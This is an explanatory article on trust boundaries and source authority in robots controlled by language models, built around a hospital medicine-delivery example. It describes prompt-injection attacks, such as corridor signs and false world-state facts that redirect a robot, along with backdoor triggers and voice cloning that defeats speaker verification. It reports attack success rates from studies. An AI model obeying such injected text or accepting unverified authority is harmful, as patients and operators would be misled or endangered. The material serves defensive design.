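# Trust boundaries and source authority in robots controlled by language models

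## How a robot run by a language model takes in information and acts

A robot controlled by a language model takes requests in ordinary words and uses a large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict text, to work out which actions will fulfil them. Conventional robots mostly run on structured goals, sensor streams and fixed software interfaces. A robot with a language model may also take in signs on a wall, retrieved web pages, its own stored history and messages from other robots. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of 58 attack records and 61 defence records, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trace the security problem to this openness to outside material, because content that enters the control loop can direct the robot's physical actions. An attacker may therefore be able to move a robot's arm by placing a sentence where the robot will read it,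 without breaking into the motor controller.

A source is any person, device, data store, service or scene from which information reaches the robot's decision-making. A source's authority is what it is allowed to change: the facts the robot relies on, its route, its goal, its safety rules, or nothing. A trust boundary is a point where information passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more privileged one.

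### One task through the loop

Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to take a meal tray from room 12 to the kitchen. The request goes to the planner, the language model (or vision-language model, if it also accepts images) that turns a task and the current situation into a sequence of robot actions. The robot's memory adds a note from last week that the kitchen door sticks. Cameras and range sensors add observations, meaning information about the world that may inform a plan but is not an order.

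The planner rarely works from raw camera images. Other software first condenses them into a world state, a structured description of objects, positions, the robot's condition and the results of its last actions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the world state into four parts in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, an attack study from largely the same Wuhan University group as the survey. The parts are objects and their attributes, relations between objects, what the robot can do with each object at this stage of the task, and feedback from execution. For the tray, the world state might record that the tray is on the bedside table, that the robot can grasp it, that the gripper is empty and that the last movement succeeded.

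The planner uses the request, the memory and the world state to produce a plan: go to room 12, grasp the tray, go to the kitchen, put the tray down. Each step calls a skill, a predefined action that accepts parameters such as a place or an object. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation stage at this point, which converts the plan into software calls, short scripts or motor commands. The motors turn, the sensors record what happened, and the planner receives a new world state. If the grasp failed, the planner can try again or choose another way to reach the goal. Two early systems, SayCan and Inner Monologue, set this pattern. SayCan tied the model's proposals to what the robot could physically do, and Inner Monologue fed the results of each action back to the model.

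In their survey, Liu and colleagues write the loop as a chain:

$$\text{task, memory, observation} \to \text{world state} \to \text{reasoning} \to \text{plan} \to \text{action} \to \text{robot condition} \to \text{physical world}$$

Memory here includes any material the robot has retrieved, and the reasoning happens inside the model. Each pass along the chain is one step, and in the next step the robot observes the changed world.

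The important gap in this chain is between the world state and the physical world, because the planner works only from a description of the world. If that description wrongly puts the tray in room 14, the planner will send the robot to room 14, even though nobody has moved the tray or changed the nurse's order.

The work may be split across several machines. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides such robots into four layers: physical parts, system software and middleware, algorithms and decisions, and cloud services and data. The planner belongs to the third layer. Its inputs and outputs travel through middleware such as ROS 2, the widely used open-source software that a robot's components use to exchange messages, and the model may run on a remote service. So even a tray delivery crosses several trust boundaries, most of which the nurse cannot see.

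Feng and colleagues argue that these robots differ from chatbots because the loop includes physical movement, whose dynamics can amplify a mistake before anyone corrects it. A wrong turn also changes what the camera sees next, which affects the next decision. A filter cannot judge the danger of a command from its wording alone. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is harmless in open space but catastrophic beside a cliff.

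### Planners that call skills, and models that output motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) skips most of the visible stages and maps images and language directly to robot motion. It outputs numerical codes for movement, continuous control values or short batches of movements. It may never represent the world state, the reasoning or the plan in a form that a person or another program could read.

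This difference matters a lot for security. A planner that calls skills produces a plan in text or code before the robot moves, so a separate program can compare the plan with the order and refuse a step that doesn't belong, such as entering the pharmacy during a tray delivery. A VLA may produce no such plan to inspect, and Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that limits may then be enforceable only on the movement commands themselves. A limit on those commands can stop the arm from moving too fast, but it's much harder to see how it could detect that the arm is reaching for the wrong person's medicine.

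VLAs now attract more attack research than language-model planners do. Of the survey's 58 attack records, 25 concern VLAs and 14 concern planners. According to the survey, these counts should not be read as a measure of risk, since they partly reflect which systems are fashionable and easy to benchmark.

### Why the model cannot tell who may command it

The planner's input is usually a single text. It begins with the developers' standing instructions, and software then adds the nurse's request, the world state, the note about the door and whatever an outside tool returned. The model processes all of it as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the tokens that should follow.

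In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an attack on databases. An attacker who types database commands into a web form can sometimes get the database to run them. Programmers can prevent this completely with a parameterised query, which puts the visitor's input in a slot whose contents the database engine never executes. A language model has no such slot. Developers can label some passages as data and train the model to prefer instructions from certain positions, but the labels are themselves tokens, and the training only makes some continuations more likely than others. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully prevented. This is a judgement about current models, not a proof, but it seems the right working assumption for anyone building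 a robot controlled by one.

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though its source has no authority to give one. The term dates from 2022, when it described a new weakness in applications that pasted untrusted content into the same prompt as the developer's instructions.

A direct injection arrives through the task channel, the interface through which the robot accepts orders. For example, a visitor might speak into the microphone meant for nurses. An indirect injection arrives through any other content. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve the candidate. The applicant does not need access to the screening system. For a robot, the injected text could be on a box label, in a retrieved document or in a stored note. Every sensor and file reader may work correctly in these cases. The failure comes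 afterwards, when the planner treats a description of the scene as a command.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for the underlying fault, the "confused deputy", long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, collected statistics on which features people used. So that it could save these statistics, the operators gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's optional debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same home directory, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

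The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the user's behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler running with authority from both the operators and the user, with no way to specify which authority applied to which file. He found the obvious fixes inadequate. A check for the name of the billing file would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, and a ban on the whole directory would block people with legitimate access to it. A new system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities worked until some applications turned out to need more than two. He proposed capabilities instead, which are tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it, so that users could pass on only permissions they already had.

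The planner in the hospital is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It can call every skill the operators installed, and it acts on text from people who could call none of them. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", and "inherently" marks a difference from the compiler. The compiler received the two file names by separate paths, so a programmer could attach a separate permission to each. The planner receives the nurse's words and the words on the label in one token sequence, so the system around the model has to keep them apart. Without that separation, the operator should assume the worst case that David C describes, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call.

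### Five questions about a message

"Can the robot trust this message?" runs several questions together, and different evidence answers each:

1. Who sent it?
2. Has anyone altered it on the way?
3. Is it fresh?
4. Is it true?
5. May it change what the robot does?

A digital signature lets a recipient check who signed a message and detect any later change to it, but it does not show when the message was sent. Shirey (2007) notes in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* that data whose origin a recipient has verified may come from any time in the past. Someone could record a nurse's signed order to unlock a ward door and replay it the next night, and the signature would still be valid. Systems guard against this with a timestamp or a single-use number.

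Shirey also distinguishes the integrity of data from the correctness of what it represents and from the trustworthiness of its source. Integrity means only that nobody has changed or destroyed the data without permission, so a false sensor reading can reach the planner with its integrity intact.

*A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1990) sets out the inferences as distinct steps. Suppose that P and Q share a secret key and P receives a statement X encrypted under it. The key alone lets P conclude only that Q once said X. If X is also fresh, P may conclude that Q believes X now. P may believe X only if Q also has jurisdiction over X, meaning that Q is an authority on that matter.

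Even the full chain does not give a robot everything it needs. In the final step, P accepts X because it trusts Q, without checking whether X is true. Burrows and colleagues did not try to handle a participant who is genuine but untrustworthy. Their notion of jurisdiction also applies to statements, such as whether a key is good, but an order is neither true nor false. The operator has to write a separate rule for whether Q may send the robot somewhere.

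In the hospital example, a faulty door sensor sends a signed, unaltered and current message that the fire door is open when it is shut. The message is genuine but false, and a robot that checks only signatures will drive into the door. A visitor correctly tells the robot that the kitchen has moved to the second floor, and orders it to go there. Her information could be worth checking against the building plan, but she has no authority to give the order, because the task belongs to the nurse. Liu and colleagues propose in their survey that each item should reach the planner with a label that answers such questions about authenticity, truth and authority, like the label an authority record provides.

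### Two ways to count a successful attack

Researchers who test attacks on robots need two counts, since a planner can adopt an attacker's goal and the robot can still fail to achieve it. Let *N* be the number of test tasks and *Gₐ* the attacker's goal, put as a condition that someone can check, such as "the tray is in the storeroom". Let *pᵢ* be the plan in task *i* and *xᵢ* the final state of the real or simulated world. The planning-level and execution-level attack success rates are then

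$$\text{P-ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[p_i \models G_a] \qquad \text{E-ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_i^{\text{final}} \models G_a]$$

where the term after each sum is 1 if the plan, or the final state, satisfies the attacker's goal and 0 if it does not.

The planning-level and execution-level rates can differ widely. In their attack study, Liu and colleagues planted false facts in the world state without changing the user's order. They ran one set of tests in a simulated household on ProgPrompt, in which a language model writes robot plans as small programs, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the planner. Averaged over three runs, the planning-level rate was 100.00% and the execution-level rate was 47.06%. Some plans included actions that the simulator did not support or whose preconditions were not met, and others required objects that were missing or out of reach. A low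 execution-level rate may therefore be due to a clumsy robot or a limited simulator rather than a sound defence.

The success rate also depends on the choice of *N*. In the attack study, *N* includes only tasks that the robot completes when nobody interferes, so that its ordinary failures aren't mistaken for the effects of an attack. On ProgPrompt, these made up 45.33% of tasks. If *N* included every task in the set, the same number of successful attacks at the execution level would give a rate of about 21%.

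A planning-level rate on its own can also mislead a buyer who compares models. Across three simulated environments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna had similar average rates at the execution level, 45.75% and 46.44%, but their planning-level averages were 99.12% and 79.06%. A buyer who saw only the planning-level rates could conclude that GPT-5.6-luna had a clear advantage. For a VLA without a readable plan, testers have only the execution-level rate.

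That rate also doesn't count attacks that change the robot's actions without achieving the attacker's goal. If a robot heads for the wrong room and gets stuck halfway, for example, the attack counts as a failure. To capture such cases, Liu and colleagues also scored how far each sequence of actions departed from the undisturbed one. On ProgPrompt, injected commands changed the actions more than false facts did (4.59 against 3.01) but achieved the attacker's goal less often (in 32.15% of tasks against 47.06%).

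## Listing the information sources and deciding what each may change

A robot carrying medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward might receive information from seven sources. A nurse logged in at the ward's terminal gives the order. On the way, a visitor speaks to the robot, its camera reads a corridor sign, and its memory returns a note from last week. The lift controller reports which lifts are running, a cloud model interprets a difficult image, and a second robot sends a message about the corridor ahead. The hospital has to decide what each source may change.

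What each source may change should be decided before the robot sets off, because the content of a message is a poor guide to its authority. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a robot ordered to take a medicine package to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. Its camera reads a printed notice that Station 101 has closed and that packages should go to Station 103. A physical safety check would approve every step of the route to Station 103, because the route involves no collision or speeding. Whether the notice is genuine, out of date or malicious, it has no authority to change where the medicine goes.

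### Twelve places where an attack can enter

The hospital first needs to list every path into the planner. It can use the Wuhan University survey by Liu and colleagues as a checklist. The survey groups twelve entry points, which it calls attack surfaces, into five layers. For each entry point, the table below gives an example from the medicine robot and the number of the survey's 58 attack and 61 defence records that concern it. The records run to August 15, 2026, and one record can count under several entry points.

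| Layer | Entry point | In the medicine robot | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Models, training data and components | The planner model that a supplier provides | 16 | 12 |
| Information input | User instructions | The nurse's order | 15 | 8 |
| Information input | Context, memory and retrieved documents | The stored note | 2 | 2 |
| Information input | Text and symbols in the surroundings | The corridor sign | 10 | 5 |
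| Information input | Cameras, microphones and other sensors | The image of the corridor | 29 | 20 |
| Information input | World state, location and the robot's own condition | The entry that says the package is in the drawer | 4 | 8 |
| Cognition and decision | Reasoning inside the model | The planner's intermediate steps | 12 | 10 |
| Cognition and decision | Goals and plans | The list of steps to the ward | 17 | 22 |
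| Cognition and decision | Actions, code and skill calls | The call that opens the drawer | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Middleware, networks and outside services | The links to the lift controller and the cloud model | 6 | 2 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Other robots | The second robot's message | 4 | 4 |
| Physical execution and availability | Motion control and stopping | The commands to the wheels | 5 | 18 |

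Of the twelve rows, the five input rows and the two infrastructure rows concern information on its way to the planner. The hospital has to decide what that information may change. The other five rows concern the robot's own parts, such as its model, its plans and its wheel commands. No outside source should be able to write to those parts directly, so the hospital protects them by restricting access.

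A list of attacks can miss an ordinary data path, so it helps to go through the robot a second time, interface by interface. Feng and colleagues name the interfaces between their four layers. Device drivers and signal lines connect the hardware to the system software, and middleware messages connect the system software to the planner. Remote calls, status reports and software updates connect the planner to the cloud. The update channel is easy to overlook because nothing from it appears in the prompt, but an update can replace the planner.

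The list should also cover every model in the robot. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studies a system in which one language model plans, another chooses actions and a third verifies whether the task is complete. All three read the same prompt, which contains the task, the robots' observations, memory and subtasks, so a sentence injected into it reaches the verifier as well as the planner. The study used a separate checker, which contained no language model and read the simulator's true state, so that injected text would not distort its measurements.

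The survey lists only 2 attack and 2 defence records on memory and retrieved documents, 6 attack and 2 defence records on middleware and outside services, and 4 of each on other robots. These counts reflect research attention, not risk, and Liu and colleagues add that memory, cloud services and robot fleets may matter a great deal in real deployments. Four of the medicine robot's seven sources (the note, the lift controller, the cloud model and the second robot) arrive through these channels, so the hospital has little published work to rely on for them and will have to do much of the testing itself.

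### The first boundary an attacker crosses

An attack on a robot usually passes through several of the twelve points before the robot moves. Liu and colleagues assign the attack to the earliest boundary where the attacker directly makes information untrustworthy, and record everything after that as propagation.

Two attacks that look alike show why this is useful. In the first, someone hangs a printed sign in the corridor that redirects deliveries. This is an indirect injection. The camera captures the words correctly, so the entry point is text in the surroundings. In the second, someone shines a light or puts up a pattern that distorts the camera image, and the robot misreads the ward number on a genuine door plate. The entry point here is the sensor.

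The medicine may end up in the same wrong ward in both cases, but the fixes differ. A more robust vision model would help against the distorted image but not against the attacker's printed sign, which it might even read more reliably. A rule that signs cannot change the destination protects against the printed sign, but it doesn't help a robot that has mistaken one ward for another.

For harder cases, the survey gives twelve yes-or-no questions, in the order of the table, and takes the first direct point of attack as the entry point. If someone trains hidden behaviour into the planner and triggers it later with an object in the corridor, the entry point is the supply chain, although the trigger is visual. If the second robot itself sends a false claim, the entry point is the other robot, but if an attacker alters an honest message on the network, it is the middleware. The survey counts a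 false tool result, such as one from the lift controller, as corrupted context, but it counts an attack on the network or on the controller's credentials as a middleware attack.

The questions need care when information has moved. Suppose the robot read a malicious sign last week and saved its contents as a note. Because the question about memory comes before the one about surroundings, someone who asks only where the planner found the text will answer "memory". But the attacker acted on the sign, so the sign is the entry point under the first-boundary rule. The hospital should therefore give the note no more authority than the sign had. The robot can enforce this limit only if the note still records where it came from.

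### The authority record

An authority record is a label that travels with each item and states its source, the evidence of the sender's identity, its time, the evidence of its integrity and its permitted influence. Liu and colleagues propose these fields as a direction for future work, not as a tested standard. For two items in the hospital, the record might look like this:

| Field | The nurse's order | The corridor sign |
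|---|---|---|
| Source | Order form on the ward terminal | Text in a camera image |
| Identity evidence | The nurse's login | None |
| Time | Sent at 14:02, expires at 14:30 | Read at 14:09 |
| Integrity evidence | Signature over the whole order | None for the sign; perhaps a signature on the image |
| Permitted influence | Package, destination, route and stopping, for this delivery | Information only |

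The *source* is the channel through which the item entered. Chepuri and Srivastava use eight source labels: operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieval, memory and model. The label records where a value entered, not whether it is true. Ordinary software must assign the label at the point of entry. In their experiments, the test program assigned the labels, because a planner misled by an attacker may also misreport where it got a destination.

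*Identity evidence* supports the claim about who sent the item. The next section explains how a robot checks a person's identity. *Integrity evidence* shows whether anyone has changed the item since it was sent or captured. It has to be relevant to the decision the robot is making. A signature from the camera could show that the image reached the planner unaltered, but it can't show who printed the sign.

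The *time* field must record when the item was created as well as when it lapses. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (Khalastchi, 2026), which draws lessons from a three-year project to build social robots on ROS 2, gives the example of a person who said ten minutes ago that a door was locked. The robot may store that the person said so, but it would need a recent sensor reading to store "the door is locked". Khalastchi would also attach a scope, a confidence level and a verification status to each claim. He admits that such checks add delay and complexity, and suggests that how much the robot verifies a claim should depend on how it will use it.

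*Permitted influence* lists what the item may change. Chepuri and Srivastava define it from the other side. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of source labels. For each field $f$ of a task, the policy names the sources that may set it:

$$\text{AllowedSrc}(f) \subseteq \mathcal{P}$$

For the medicine robot, only the operator and the supervisor could set the destination, and only a trusted sensor could update the robot's current position. Setting allowed sources for each value is more precise than giving the whole prompt one trust score, because a single prompt can contain a signed order, text from a sign and the model's own commentary.

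Records are easiest to lose when software summarises. Suppose the nurse approves handing the package to the ward clerk, and a later summary says only "handover approved". That wording would allow a handover to anyone on the ward. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests linking each claim in a summary to the original statement, so that the system can check what the statement supported and whether its source could approve the action. The review treats this as an open problem when a summary blends claims from several sources. A cautious hospital could give blended text no more influence than its least trusted part and keep orders out of summaries.

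### A table for the medicine robot

The hospital can now fill in a table of permitted influence. The column headings need exact meanings, or people will argue about every cell:

- *May inform*: the planner may weigh the item as evidence about the world.
- *May stop*: the item is enough on its own to make the robot stop or wait.
- *May reroute*: the item is enough on its own to change the path to the same destination.
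- *May change the goal*: the item can change the package, the recipient, the destination or the deadline.
- *May change safety rules*: the item can change limits such as top speed, forbidden areas and who may open the drawer.

| Source | May inform | May stop | May reroute | May change the goal | May change safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-in nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes, within approved areas | Yes, for the nurse's own deliveries | No |
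| Visitor | Yes, as an unverified report | Yes, for a short pause | No | No | No |
| Corridor sign | Yes, as text seen at a given place and time | Only while the robot asks the nurse | No | No | No |
| Stored note | Yes, with its age and origin | No | No | No | No |
| Lift controller | Yes, about lifts | Yes, at the lift | Yes, to another approved lift | No | No |
| Cloud model | Yes, as a suggestion | No | No | No | No |
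| Second robot | Yes, as a claim to check | Yes, for a short wait where paths cross | No | No | No |

Another hospital could reasonably fill in some of these cells differently. Most cells follow a shorter policy by Chepuri and Srivastava. In that policy, an authenticated operator can create or update a task, while camera text, speech and retrieved documents can only provide information, and a model can only propose actions. The "may stop" column is the most debatable, because anyone who can stop a robot can also keep it from working. The section on signs and labels discusses this further.

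A source's authority depends on what is being decided, so the sources can't be ranked in a single order of trust. The lift controller can send the robot to another lift, which a visitor cannot do, but it has no more authority than the visitor over which ward gets the medicine.

A sign can still affect the route indirectly. If a sign marks a corridor as closed and the robot's range sensors detect a barrier, the robot may take another approved corridor. The sensor reading permits the change. This is an example of endorsement, a defined check that raises the trust given to an item for one stated use. Here, the check covers only the sign's claim that the corridor is closed.

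The last column contains only "No" because no source the robot meets during a delivery, including the nurse, can loosen a safety rule. Someone has to be able to change these rules, but through a separate process. Chepuri and Srivastava require more approvals when the risk is higher. One operator is enough for a public corridor, a restricted area may need a supervisor too, and disabling a safety interlock may require a set number of people from a larger group.

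The goal column needs to cover the object as well as the destination, since in a hospital bringing the wrong medicine is a worse error than going to the wrong corridor. Chepuri and Srivastava gave two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, a signed task and then fed them untrusted text meant to alter it. Haiku proposed 23 unauthorised actions in 120 trials, and 17 of these actions replaced the approved object with a different one. A policy that protected only the destination would have missed most of them.

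Qwen proposed 86 unauthorised actions in its 120 trials, and the other model proposed 23. This large gap is a good reason not to leave the table to the planner's judgement. A separate program that compared each action with the signed task rejected all 109 unauthorised actions. The trials used no robot or simulator, and they show only that the program applied its policy.

In an early run, the robot was supposed to be allowed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the policy omitted this condition and the program approved an unwarranted return. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the program rejected the same action. An operator should expect to find such omissions in any first version of the table. The section on planner design explains how to enforce the table once it is correct.

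The table must also allow legitimate changes. If Station 101 has closed, the nurse can issue a new signed order for Station 103, which replaces the old one. Chepuri and Srivastava propose testing each unauthorised change alongside an identical change that carries a valid signature. A robot that refuses both is secure against the notice, but it is of little use to the ward because staff can't change its orders.

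### Passing authority on

The nurse may want a colleague to take over a delivery, or the robot may need the second robot to carry the package across the last ward. The basic rule for passing on permission comes from capabilities, the permission-carrying tokens that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy problem. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states that the holder of a capability should be able to derive a weaker one to pass on, but never a stronger one.

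*AgentCap* (2026) turns this into conditions that a program can check. A grant names an action $a$, a resource $r$, a number of permitted calls $b$, an expiry time $e$ and a remaining depth $d$, which says how many more times holders may pass it on. A new grant, marked with a prime, is valid only if

$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d$$

Suppose the first robot may open the door of Ward 4 twice before 14:30, with a depth of 1. It can give the second robot permission to open the same door once before 14:20, with a depth of 0. The second robot cannot pass this permission on, because no smaller depth exists. It also cannot open the drug store, because the resource has to stay the same. The conditions only compare each new grant with the grant it came from, so the first robot could still give two other robots two openings each unless the hospital keeps a shared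 count.

Handing over the nurse's login token would give the robot far too much access, although it would be simpler. *CAPMAS* (2026) explains that nobody can alter a standard identity token after its issuer has signed it, so a holder who delegates has to pass on all the access it grants. In its example, software agents that need only project files also receive access to personnel files. Similarly, a robot with a nurse's full token might be able to read patient records. Some capability tokens avoid this because the holder can restrict them without contacting the issuer, which would suit a robot that loses its network connection in a lift.

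The record should show the whole chain of delegation, from the person who first gave the authority to the machine that acts on it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends this for every handoff, and also recommends that each grant state whether its holder may delegate. A hospital might well forbid a robot to delegate its authority over controlled drugs.

### When authority ends

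The simplest limit on an order is an expiry time. The nurse's order expires at 14:30, so the robot will reject it if an attacker replays it that night. But many orders should end when a particular event happens. Once the robot has delivered the package, that order should no longer allow it to open the drawer, even if it is only 14:10.

Khalastchi describes an office robot, Alice, whose host asked it to tell him when a visitor arrived. The visitor came and the two men were already talking when, about ninety seconds later, Alice rolled up and announced him. The task had a trigger but no event that would make it unnecessary. Khalastchi advises naming in advance the events that complete, cancel or expire a task, or that call for a question. He also warns that a general timeout can drop a duty that still matters, and that a robot should not silently cancel an explicit instruction based on a guess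 about its purpose.

How long an order stays in force should depend on what kind of order it is. In *Structured Authority Injection*, Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a channel through which an operator corrects a language model that directs several robots. The operator fills in a typed form, and the planner can read the resulting record but cannot edit it. A correction about urgency ends when the job does. A correction about strategy can last for the whole mission or for a fixed number of planning rounds. The paper is inconsistent about constraints, such as a ban on using a robot with a failing battery. In one passage a constraint lasts until the operator lifts it, and in another it ends when the affected job is complete. For the medicine robot, a ban on entering an isolation room should outlast a single delivery.

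Expiry can also strand the robot. At 14:31 it may be in a corridor with medicine in its drawer and no authority to deliver it. The original order should therefore include a fallback, such as returning the medicine to the pharmacy.

### When sources disagree

If two sources give conflicting information, the robot should look for more evidence. For example, the lift controller may report that a lift is working while the second robot reports that its door is jammed. The controller is normally the authority on lifts, but the second robot may have just seen the door. The first robot could settle the matter with little effort by calling the lift.

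Restrictions are also fairly easy to combine. In Chepuri and Srivastava's scheme, an action must pass every check before the robot may perform it, so the stricter limit always applies. If the nurse orders a route through a forbidden area, the robot refuses that route and asks for another.

Conflicts between orders need a rule that ordinary software can apply, because a planner may resolve the same conflict differently each time. Tran and colleagues rank constraints above priorities and priorities above strategies. Within one class, a later correction replaces an earlier one about the same robot or task. This works well enough for a single operator, but with two nurses it would give the robot to whoever spoke last. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes reconciling several people's policies as an unsolved research problem. For now, the hospital could let the nurse who ordered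 a delivery control it and send any dispute to a supervisor.

A fixed ranking determines which order takes precedence, but the planner may still not follow it. Tran and colleagues tested nine models in eight simulated scenarios, with five runs for each model and condition. With the operator's records, GPT-OSS-20B went from completing none of the tasks to completing all of them in two scenarios. In another, where an urgent task appeared late, its success rate fell from 0.80 to 0.17. Claude Haiku's success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.50 in a scenario that required robots to move in formation. The models without the records received no guidance from the operator, so some of the gains may come from the extra information rather than the records' typed form.

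### Items without a record

Eventually, an item will reach the planner without a label, perhaps because a technician added a sensor or an old program dropped the record. The safest default is to let the planner use the item as information from an unknown source, but not let the item change anything. If an unlabelled item had the authority of its apparent sender, an attacker could gain that authority just by removing the label.

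The same caution applies to the plan the model produces. Chepuri and Srivastava reject an action, or ask for clarification, if a required field is missing or ambiguous. The software must not fill the gap with the nearest object or with a destination taken from untrusted text. If the medicine robot is told to "take the package to the ward" and there are two packages in the drawer, it should ask which one to take.

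This default makes the robot somewhat less available, because a lost label or a failed clock can halt a legitimate delivery. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore approve a few emergency actions in advance, each under its own narrow conditions: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. They also warn that it is easy to accidentally build a robot that carries out the planner's raw output when the program that checks authority crashes.

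## Identifying the people who give orders

The hospital's table lets a logged-in nurse redirect her own deliveries and lets a visitor change almost nothing. A robot that mistakes the visitor for the nurse will give the visitor the nurse's permissions. To use the table correctly, the robot needs evidence of who gave each order, and it must keep that evidence attached to the order until the job is done. Keeping the evidence attached gets less attention than collecting it, and may be harder.

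### Five ways to check a person

| Method | What it proves | Replay, copying and cloning | Cost in daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| App or terminal login | Someone with the nurse's credentials opened this session | A well-built session resists replay, but a shared password or an unlocked screen defeats it | Staff must stop, reach a device and log in |
| Signed task ticket | Someone with the signing key issued this exact order | A single-use number and an expiry time block replay | Every change needs a new ticket |
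| Badge or phone nearby | The device is close to the robot | An attacker can copy simple badges, or relay the signal from a badge that is further away | Very low, until someone loses or lends a badge |
| Face recognition | A face like the nurse's is in view | A photo or video may pass unless the system checks for a live face | Hands-free, but masks and poor light interfere, and the hospital must store face data |
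| Speaker verification | A voice like the nurse's spoke | A recording or a cloned voice may pass | Hands-free, but the system rejects some genuine staff |

Unlike a badge, face recognition or a voice match, the ticket covers the content of the order. The other three methods show only that a particular person is probably present, so software has to infer that this person gave the order. That inference can easily go wrong in a corridor. If a nurse wearing a badge walks past while a visitor is talking, a robot that only looks for a badge within two metres will attribute the visitor's words to the nurse.

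Tickets and logins work best together. The nurse logs in and fills in a form, and the software signs the whole order. This seems the right default for any order that decides where medicine goes. The hands-free methods suit minor requests, such as asking the robot to wait, and can help the robot work out whom to ask for confirmation.

### How well software recognises a voice

Speaker verification deserves a closer look because talking is the most natural way to command a robot. The software compares a new recording with one that the person enrolled earlier, gives the pair a similarity score $s$, and accepts the speaker if $s$ reaches a threshold $\theta$. It can make two kinds of error:

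$$\text{FAR}(\theta) = P(s \ge \theta \mid \text{impostor}) \qquad \text{FRR}(\theta) = P(s < \theta \mid \text{genuine speaker})$$

A higher threshold lowers the false acceptance rate (FAR) and raises the false rejection rate (FRR). Researchers usually report the equal error rate, the value of FAR and FRR at the threshold where they are equal.

One recent speaker verification system has an equal error rate of 0.14% on a standard test of English media speech. Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026), in *OpenSVBench*, cite this figure and show that it is a poor guide to accuracy in other settings. They ran 18 public systems on recordings from 11 kinds of conditions, including distant microphones, accents and overlapping speech. The best system's average equal error rate was 9.96%.

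Robot commands are often short, and the systems make more errors on short clips. The average error rate across the 18 systems was 31.2% for half-second clips and 4.7% for three-second clips on one collection of recordings, and 36.1% and 15.6% on another. Heavy overlap between speakers produced error rates of 17.6% and 30.0% on two collections. Shangguan and colleagues did not tune the systems for any of these conditions, so a hospital could probably get lower error rates by adapting one to its own corridors.

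Adaptation seems to help. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) retrained a compact model on more varied and deliberately degraded speech. Its equal error rate fell from 1.60% to 0.35% on four-second clips, and from 7.21% to 1.99% across 26 artificial distortions. They caution that a rate below 1% on this benchmark does not prove that a system will perform well in real conditions.

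The equal error rate also understates how often a robot would reject genuine speakers in a hospital, which would want a much stricter threshold. *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) reports results from a hard test in which the two speakers share a gender and nationality. A standard verifier rejected 13.38% of genuine speakers when it accepted 1 impostor in 1,000, and 27.92% when it accepted 1 in 10,000. If nurses gave 100 spoken orders a day, the robot would reject about 28 of them at the stricter setting, and staff would soon look for a way to bypass the check.

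### Cloned voices

All these figures assume that impostors use their own voices. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, trained three open-source cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. Their verifier had a threshold meant to admit only 1 human impostor in 10,000. Clones from the three systems got through in 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of attempts. The verifier was a research model they trained themselves, so the rates may not apply to commercial products.

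An attacker may need only a few seconds of speech. *VoxMorph* (2026) describes a method that blends two people's voices from five seconds of audio, with a 67.8% success rate against a strict verifier. The risk is mainly at enrolment, where storing a blended voice might let two people use the same account.

A second program can try to detect synthetic speech, but its accuracy depends heavily on whether its training data included speech from the cloning system. The detector that Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.83% on the systems in its training data and 24.84% on eight others, though the second test used only 326 clips. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 8.52% for a different detector on ASVspoof 5, a large public test, with rates above 20% for two of the synthesis methods.

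Vendors claim much better results. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a company's report on its own products, gives an error rate of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5 and three errors in 4,524 files on a commercial leaderboard. Even if these numbers are right, they do not show how well the detector would work with a hospital ward's microphones or against future cloning systems.

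Staff can't reliably tell real voices from fake ones by listening. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people, who correctly identified 71.2% of the fake clips and only 64.1% of the real ones. Colleagues who know a voice well might do better. Still, a voice match should count as a clue to who is speaking but never be enough on its own to redirect medicine.

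### Where identity gets lost

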